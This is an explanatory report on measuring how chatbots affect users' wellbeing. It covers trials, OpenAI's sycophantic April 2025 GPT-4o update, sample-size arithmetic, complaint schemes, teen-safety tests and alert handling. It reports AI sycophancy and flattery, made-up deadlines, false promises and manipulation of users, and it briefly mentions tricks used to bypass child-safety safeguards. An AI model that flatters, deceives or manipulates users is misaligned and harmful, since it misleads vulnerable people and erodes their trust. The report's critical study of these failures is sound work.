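A randomized trial can separate the two because chance decides who gets which version, so the groups should start with about the same amount of distress. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied this work. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

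On average, participants ended the month less lonely, but they also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how people would have fared without it.

The comparison between voice and text had mixed results. When the researchers adjusted for usage time, people who used either voice reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who used text. But with longer use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. The adjustment is a weakness, because the version people received may have influenced how long they used it. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition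 among the heaviest tenth of users.

A later British experiment isolated the chatbot's behaviour more clearly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) added different amounts of a fixed pattern to a Meta model's internal computations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

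At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions felt more attached, and their sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. Because the study assigned versions at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment, even in people who weren't looking for it. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects.

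Other trials are more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships between people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks and people who played word games. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users wanted more contact with others, which could mean that the chatbot encouraged them or left them unsatisfied.

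Evidence also suggests that products built for wellbeing can benefit users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of the app Flourish at several institutions. Participants had to use the app twice a week, but they used it about three and a half days a week on average. Their sense of belonging and of closeness to their university improved, while the control group's stayed almost level. Flourish was also the only app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit with no manipulative replies to goodbyes. These results may not hold for companion apps whose makers earn more when people stay longer.

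Individual users describe large benefits too. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a woman said her AI companion reminded her to take her medication, and that she now took it much more reliably. A man in the same study said his companion had helped him manage stress so well that he stopped his medication and therapy. He considered this a success, and it may have been one, but a satisfaction survey couldn't distinguish it from a case where he was about to relapse.

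The trials lasted only weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that people who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, partly because they had less contact with others. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this dropout, but people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using the app.

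*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) could reconcile such findings. From interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, it concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, for better or worse. Thirty volunteers can't show how common either outcome is. But if the idea is right, a trial could find an average effect near zero even though the chatbot had helped some people and harmed others.

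### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can miss even a harm that affects a large share of its users if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it gave them lines that celebrated hunger.

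The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores OpenAI used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The company also found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

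Before the launch, the standard automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new model. But flattery can improve all three, so the test could not distinguish a more useful model from a more flattering one.

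Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It chose the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April, and its staff spent the next two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy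 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

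These are sensible changes, though the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't show how consistently the company has applied them. The sycophancy tests should help most in catching another failure of the same kind. Early volunteers may help less, because they could like a flattering model as much as the first group did. Kirk and colleagues found that people's early ratings of a relationship-seeking chatbot overestimate how much they will approve of it later, so even a well-run preference test can favour the wrong model if it ends too soon.

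### How many users a test needs

The GPT-4o update was so flattering that a small test with the right measure could have caught it. Detecting a rare harm takes both the right measure and a very large number of users. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of being suicidal in a week, as OpenAI estimated, and a new model would raise this to 0.18%. Among 2,000 testers, there would be about three cases with the old model and three or four with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across 1.2 billion users, the same rise would mean 360,000 more people each week.

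To detect the rise, a company could randomly give the old model to one group and the new model to another. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0015 and p₂ is 0.0018. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size and a 20% chance of missing it. The company would need about 287,000 people in each group, and would expect around 431 cases in one and 517 in the other.

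This assumes a perfect detector. False flags add noise to both groups, so a study with a realistic detector needs many more people. The last column of the table assumes a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Rise in true prevalence | People per group, perfect detector | People per group, imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% to 0.18% | 287,000 | 2.25 million |
| 0.15% to 0.225% | 52,000 | 367,000 |
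| 0.15% to 0.30% | 15,700 | 94,500 |

OpenAI could reach these numbers easily, since 287,000 is about one in 4,200 of its weekly users. A companion app with 50,000 users couldn't detect the smaller rises even if every user took part. Its best chance would be to pool data with other companies using the same model.

Large tests also raise an ethical problem because they expose people to a model that may be worse for them. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part. It is unclear whether this standard covers a routine A/B test that also counts suicidal messages. If it does, volunteers may differ from other users, and people in crisis may be less likely to sign up. If companies don't count the messages, they still run the same test but learn less from it.

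### Harm to small groups

Even a very large test can miss a harm that falls on only a few users. Suppose 5% of an app's users are teenagers, and an update doubles the share of them who show suicidal signs from 0.15% to 0.30%, while adults stay at 0.15%. The overall figure rises only to 0.1575%. Even with a perfect detector, a company that looked only at the average would need about 4.3 million users in each group to detect the increase. If it examined teenagers separately, it would need only 15,700 of them in each group, or about 314,000 users of all ages. If the adults' figure fell slightly, to 0.142%, the average would stay at about 0.15%.

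The published figures have the same problem. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about 40% of conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of these had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The overall average would therefore fall if more programmers joined, even if nothing improved for people seeking relationship advice.

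Teenagers are a sizeable group in absolute terms. Nearly a third of US teenagers use AI chatbots daily, according to a Pew Research survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 (Engadget, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*). *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. Of those, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, but 6% spent more time with the AI. Emotional reliance is most likely in that 6%, who would hardly affect an average.

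Williams and Scurrell argue that companies usually test their systems with a typical adult in mind and so overlook young and old people. Teenagers, for example, find it harder to stop a rewarding activity, while some older people find it harder to judge what an AI system is and how far to trust it, yet still control their own savings. The argument is partly theoretical, and Williams and Scurrell call their framework a starting point. But the best experiments do leave out teenagers. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and it would be hard to justify randomly giving a 14-year-old a chatbot designed to create attachment.

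Companies have begun to publish figures on how teenagers use their products. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week. This is good evidence that most of them find it useful, but a teenager who asks for help with chemistry can also talk about self-harm later that night. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October.

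To measure harm to teenagers, a company also has to know which users are teenagers. OpenAI relies on the age that users give or on its own estimate, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 and writes like an adult may therefore be counted as an adult. If such teenagers face more risk than others because they don't get the protections for minors, the figures will understate harm to teenagers. Smaller groups, such as people who have recently lost a partner or stopped taking medication, are even harder to identify, because a company would have to work out something very private about each user.

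## Reports from users and tests by outsiders

A company's estimates of harm depend on its own detectors and definitions, which outsiders usually can't check. Harm also comes to light when users complain, relatives notice a change or independent testers try a product. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, people posted many examples of the model's flattery online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI noticed the problem because so many people complained about the same thing. They propose a permanent system for collecting complaints, so that a fault doesn't have to go viral before anyone deals with it.

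### How complaints become evidence

In this proposal, anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, and an administrator looks at all the reports together. For the budgeting agent that lied about a loan deadline, it could work like this:

1. An administrator sets up the scheme. This could be the company that makes the agent, a bank that offers it to customers, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.
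2. Users, and possibly their relatives, send in reports. A report might include the conversation, the user's age and a note about why the deadline seemed false. It can describe one reply or several weeks of conversation.
3. The administrator looks for patterns. Software can group similar reports, or a statistical test can run as they arrive and raise an alarm once there are too many to blame on chance.
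4. If the pattern is serious enough, the administrator acts. The company could restore the previous model, while a charity could go to the press or gather evidence for a lawsuit.

One report of a false deadline could be a misunderstanding. But if 200 people on different days say the agent told them the same offer ended that night, the agent is almost certainly making up the deadline.

A company that runs its own reporting scheme can compare reports with its logs and fix the fault itself, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside organization can put pressure on the company, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

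Some systems collect complaints without looking for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. After ChatGPT falsely promised to report Allan Brooks's case, he wrote to OpenAI's support team, which similarly treated him as a single customer with a question.

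### Lessons from vaccine side effects

The closest model for the proposal is VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Its analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. When doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, it was unclear who was at risk. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have confirmed this sooner. A similar scheme for AI agents could detect harm to teenagers, but only if it recorded users' ages.

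Most people who are harmed never file a report, and nobody knows exactly what share do. Suppose a companion app receives 300 reports of emotional reliance in a month. If one in ten affected users files a report, 3,000 people are affected, but if only one in 1,000 does, 300,000 are. Some groups also report more readily than others, so the group with the most reports may not be the most harmed.

The total number of users may also be unknown. Health authorities know roughly how many doses of a vaccine people have received, so they can calculate the number of reports per dose. A charity that collects reports about an app may not know whether the app has one million users or ten million. If reports double in a month, the app may have become more harmful, gained users or been in the news.

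Drug safety analysts partly avoid these problems by comparing the share of reports that describe a given problem across products. Suppose 60 of 400 complaints about one companion app (15%) are that it pleads with users not to leave, compared with 90 of 3,000 complaints about all other apps (3%). The ratio of the two shares, known as the proportional reporting ratio, is 5. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each app, and it isn't affected if one app's users complain more about everything.

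The ratio can still mislead. A popular video about the app's pleading could prompt more people to report that problem. If every app pleaded equally often, the ratio would be close to 1 and would hide an industry-wide problem. People can also send false reports to damage a company, as they already do with online reviews. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, starting with a test of the app.

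### Incident databases

AI incident databases cover many systems. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from news sites around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a separate source of cases.

Most entries in these databases are news events. When Dai and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database, the newest entry was number 1,075, about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The database therefore held roughly 1,000 incidents of all kinds at the time. By comparison, Anthropic's study of a single week of Claude conversations found about 720 with signs of false beliefs.

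Journalists tend to hear about harm when someone dies, sues or contacts them, so the databases contain more deaths and lawsuits than slow or minor harm. Newspapers are unlikely to report that an agent overpaid for a flight by £39, even if it happens often. The number of entries also depends on how interested the press is in AI. A rise in entries about chatbots and suicide could mean more harm, more reporting, or both. The databases show what can go wrong, but not how many users have been harmed.

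Social media is quicker but has a similar bias. GPT-4o's flattery was often funny, and anyone could produce an example of it. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly showed how many people had the same complaint. Reddit threads about delusions read as separate personal stories, which may be one reason they had less effect.

### Users who don't know they were manipulated

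All of these channels depend on someone noticing the harm, so they are especially weak at detecting manipulation. A successfully manipulated user usually believes she made her own decision and sees nothing to report. She may rate the conversation highly, as Claude users who had adopted false beliefs tended to do. Complaints therefore come mostly from people who noticed the attempt, many of whom will have resisted it.

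Complaints can fall as manipulation gets worse. Suppose an agent manipulates 1,000 users in a month, 30% of them realise it, and a tenth of those complain. The company receives 30 complaints. An update then makes the agent subtler, so that it manipulates 2,000 users but only 5% realise it. If a tenth of those complain, the company receives 10 complaints and may think the update has helped.

Relatives and friends can sometimes report what the user can't see. One of Dai and colleagues' example reports describes a model that has spent two weeks calling the writer's partner a "chosen one". The sister whose calls went unanswered could send a similar report. But relatives rarely see the conversations and may blame a chatbot for a problem that began elsewhere. The most isolated users may have nobody to report for them.

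Testers who pose as users can catch more of the problems that real users miss, because they know the facts in advance. A tester who has already found the £148 fare to Lisbon will notice when the agent calls £187 a good price. The audit of how companion apps respond to goodbyes also worked this way and found tactics that users may never have complained about.

### Testing ChatGPT as a teenager

Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group, tests products by simulating young users. In an earlier test with teen accounts, it found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI did not respond well to conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had tested ChatGPT that summer and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than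 4,000 prompts in all. *ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute's report, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

In one test of alerts to parents, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers in crisis. One of the characters, 14-year-old Amara, asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert. A complaints system would probably miss this failure, because parents who receive no alert don't know that they should have received one.

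The testers did receive four alerts from accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch, two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message. After the launch, two arrived within an hour of it. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputes this. It told ABC News, in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were active. Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement that OpenAI added to its help page after seeing the findings. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. But it didn't say how many, and the accounts that did produce alerts had probably been linked for weeks. A better test would use a linked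 account only for homework for two weeks and then describe a crisis.

The institute also checked whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for it.

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
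| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. For depression, however, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new protections may not be the cause. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information for under-18s.

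In another test, users who had registered as 19 said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this but never moved them to the teen version. These tests lasted seven days, while OpenAI says its age estimate can take two weeks. ChatGPT did refuse sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The institute receives money from technology companies, including OpenAI, but this evidently didn't soften its verdict.

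### Conversations that users donate

Tests with invented teenagers can't show what happens to real people over months. Users can donate their chat logs, as Brooks and the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study did. Researchers can then see whole conversations without the company's permission.

Donated logs can also help estimate a monitor's sensitivity, which is hard to measure with ordinary traffic. If a monitor flagged 60 of 100 donated conversations that experts had judged harmful, its sensitivity for cases like these would be about 60%. It might be lower for other cases, because people donate only after they have recognised the harm.

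Recruiting people before anything goes wrong would reduce this bias. Mozilla did something similar with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that collected data on YouTube's recommendations. According to Dai and colleagues, the data showed that the recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, especially among non-English speakers. A panel of 1,000 chatbot users could measure a common problem such as flattery but would be too small to measure rare harms such as suicidal crises.

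### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their conclusions.

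Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on much of the detail. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how Claude affects users.

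OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Their subjects are:

- Apollo Research: whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR: misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitors planned.
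- Goodfire: what models' internal computations reveal about problems in training.
- Transluce: how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

The evaluators can publish, but with restrictions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An outside researcher complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

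Transluce's work is the most closely related to harm to users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that gives Transluce access to several models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The transcripts it will receive come from training and testing, not from customers' conversations, so it may find that a test misses manipulation, but it can't learn from them how often ChatGPT manipulates real users.

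Embedded evaluators could also check the companies' published figures on user harm by examining the definitions and error rates behind them. For example, they could find out how OpenAI arrived at its figure of 0.15% for emotional attachment, and whether a slightly different definition would have doubled it. None of the assessments described so far has that aim.

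## What happens after an alert

An alert protects nobody until a person or a program acts on it. If a man writes to a chatbot, "After Friday nobody will have to worry about me," and a classifier gives his message a high score, software can change the chatbot's reply or show him a helpline within seconds. Human review takes longer, because the conversation joins a queue, which software sorts by urgency (triage). When a reviewer reaches it, she reads the earlier messages to work out whether he is about to finish medical treatment or is planning to die. She then closes the case, alerts someone who knows him or takes a stronger measure. Following up is harder, because a man who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another app or died.

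Reviewers mostly find what their employer has asked them to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If that was still true in May 2025, nobody there was looking for a conversation like Allan Brooks's, even if the classifiers could have detected one.

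By August 2025, OpenAI had described what happens when its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others. The systems send the conversation to a small team trained in the company's usage policies. The team can ban the account and, if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, contact the police. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a different job, reading chats to improve OpenAI's models.

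### More alerts than people can read

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, a woman in the article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Even a much larger team of reviewers would fall behind. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the medium threshold in the earlier example produced about 13.7 million alerts a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 1.14 million hours, or 40 hours a week for 28,500 people. If breaks, training and second opinions limited each reviewer to 30 hours of reading a week, the company would need about 38,000 reviewers.

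Five minutes is also too short to read a long conversation. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 1,250 words, which may be enough for the man's message and its context, but Brooks's million-word conversation would take 67 hours. A model could summarise long conversations first, but any mistakes in the summary would then affect the reviewer's judgment.

A company can cut the workload by raising the threshold or by having a second monitor check the alerts before people see them. The table uses the same invented error rates as the earlier examples.

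| Approach | Alerts to read per week | Full-time reviewers | Real cases no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium threshold | 13.7 million | 28,500 | 90,000 |
| High threshold | 2.6 million | 5,500 | 360,000 |
| Very high threshold | 1.2 million | 2,500 | 720,000 |
| Medium threshold, then a second monitor | 2.1 million | 4,500 | 261,000 |

Unless both monitors make the same mistakes, adding a second one is better than moving to the high threshold, since it needs fewer reviewers and misses fewer people. The company would still need thousands of reviewers.

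Another option is to read only a sample. A team of 100 could read 48,000 alerts a week, or about one in 285. If the team chose alerts at random, it could measure the monitor's precision very well, but it would reach only about 6,000 of the 1.71 million people whom the monitor had correctly flagged. If the team read the highest-scoring alerts first, it would probably reach more people in danger, provided the scores reflect severity, but OpenAI has admitted that one of its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity.

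Even a small shortage of staff causes long delays. If 50,000 alerts a week reach this team of 100, which can read 48,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week and reaches 104,000 after a year. If the team read the oldest alerts first, it would then be more than two weeks behind, far too late to help a man who mentioned Friday. Reading the newest first would keep the delay short, but the team would leave one alert in 25 unread.

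For these reasons, a company can't assign a person to every alert, so software has to handle most of them alone. This is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm.

### Interventions inside the conversation

The mildest intervention is a more careful reply, which the user may not notice. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update that, by its own count, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The New York Times investigation provides some outside support, reporting that the MIT Media Lab found the new model significantly better in conversations that simulated mental health crises.

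Later tests still found serious failures. In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, published tests in which its researchers posed as children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful, and 82% were when the testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. Because the researchers were testing the safeguards, the 41% doesn't measure how often real children receive harmful replies. ChatGPT also wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, which a distressed teenager could ask for without trying to get around the safeguards.

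Cautious replies can also make a product less useful. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, the notes about earlier signs of risk, the quality of everyday chats stayed about the same and users had no meaningful preference either way. Those notes affect few conversations, and a rule that applies to everyone reduces usefulness more. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits apply to users of all ages. According to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they also apply whatever the reason for asking, so even a history student will get less detail.

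According to the same announcement, ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Ending the conversation stops the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but it also removes any chance of the chatbot calming the person down, and the person may continue the conversation with another chatbot.

**Routing to another model.** ChatGPT can switch to a reasoning model when it detects signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI says such a model applies its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* calls the software that makes the switch a real-time router. Greater consistency is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't show that users fare better afterwards. The switch depends on detecting distress, so a person who hides it behind ordinary questions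 stays with the usual model.

When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to refer them to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that ChatGPT directs people to emergency help in the most serious cases. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, however, ChatGPT often left out the helpline number.

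Showing a user the number of a crisis line may also not be enough. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, says that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A company could at least count how many people tap the number, but that wouldn't show whether they got through or whether the call helped.

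**Break reminders** suggest a pause once a session has run long enough, so no software has to interpret what the user wrote. The idea came from OpenAI's early 2025 research with MIT on heavy users. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the investigation, OpenAI's safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the suggestion aside for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

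Those colleagues had a point about the study, but a reminder takes little work to add, and the company could have tested one on its own users. Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in about three weeks, an average of 14 hours a day, so even a very lenient timer would have gone off daily. He might still have dismissed the pop-up and kept going, because he believed that the fate of the world depended on his mathematics.

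### Alerting parents and trusted contacts

A parental alert informs a parent about something a teenager may have said in private. Once a parent and teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI promises to notify the parent when the teenager appears to be in crisis. Two organizations independently tested this promise, and both found that OpenAI usually failed to keep it.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the primary source for the tests that newspapers covered in October 2026. None of its more than a dozen new accounts triggered an alert. If 13 accounts each had an independent one in five chance of triggering an alert, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.8¹³), so the true rate for new accounts was probably below one in five. The three-hour delay after linking may explain many of these failures, but a parent who links the accounts because of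 a crisis that evening might still not be alerted in time.

The share of teenagers in crisis whose parents hear about it in time is a better measure of an alert system than the share of messages that trigger an alert. The two alerts reported from these tests in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) amount to less than half a percent of prompts, but that is not a success rate. A parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message, and a system that sent 450 alerts would be unusable.

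The Center for Countering Digital Harm's tests in November had a similar result, with ChatGPT failing to notify parents in almost all the cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis, as Newsroom America reports. Neither group's tests show how often alerts fail for real families, whose accounts may have been linked for months, but they do show that parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The institute warns that the teen version could give parents false confidence. Parents who would otherwise have asked how their child was may decide that they don't need to.

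Both tests checked for missed alerts, but neither could measure false ones. OpenAI could learn about false alerts by asking each parent, a week after the alert, whether it was correct and what they did about it. Some parents would misjudge their child or not answer, but the company would still get some follow-up data that it can't get from the conversations.

Adults can opt in to a similar safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that an adult can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers find worrying signs in the adult's conversations. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it causes the delays described above.

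One case suggests that involving a contact could help. ChatGPT advised Viktoria, a young woman, on suicide, and she later showed the messages to her mother. According to the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, she then agreed to see a psychiatrist, and she says her health has improved. OpenAI's support team told her mother that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable". But Viktoria chose to share the messages, and someone whose mother found out from an alert might have reacted differently. Trusted Contact also can't help people who never switch it on, and the loneliest users may have nobody to nominate.

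### Bans, police and the withdrawal of a model

OpenAI revokes a user's access when it detects an attempt to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. A ban keeps that person from getting more help from ChatGPT through that account, but it does nothing about the plan. The person can open another account or use another company's product, where no reviewer knows their history. Banning a suicidal user would make even less sense, because it would remove the helpline messages along with the conversation.

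Contacting the police is more intrusive because the company hands over private messages to people who can enter a home or make an arrest. In August 2025, OpenAI limited police referrals to threats against others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect people's privacy.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 15 a week, or one for every 78 million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is referring more cases than before. The total also doesn't show how many accounts the reviewers considered, how long they took or how many threats the police found credible. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report from early 2027. Unless the report includes those numbers, it would show the team's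 workload without showing how good its decisions are.

Withdrawing a model affects every user at once, without disclosing information about any of them. It suits a fault in the product, detected through a change across many conversations, rather than a danger to one person. The clearest example is OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The rollback removed the faulty version within days, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on its advice.

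### The Tumbler Ridge account

One public test of OpenAI's rules on police referrals involved harm to others rather than to the user. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's moderation tools flagged ChatGPT conversations in which the suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described gun violence. AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* reports that the company considered telling the authorities but decided against it, citing its established process for such cases.

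When this became known, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February 2026. Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, writes on its blog that he questioned the company's escalation rules and demanded more concrete safety measures. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about violent conversations the company had not reported.

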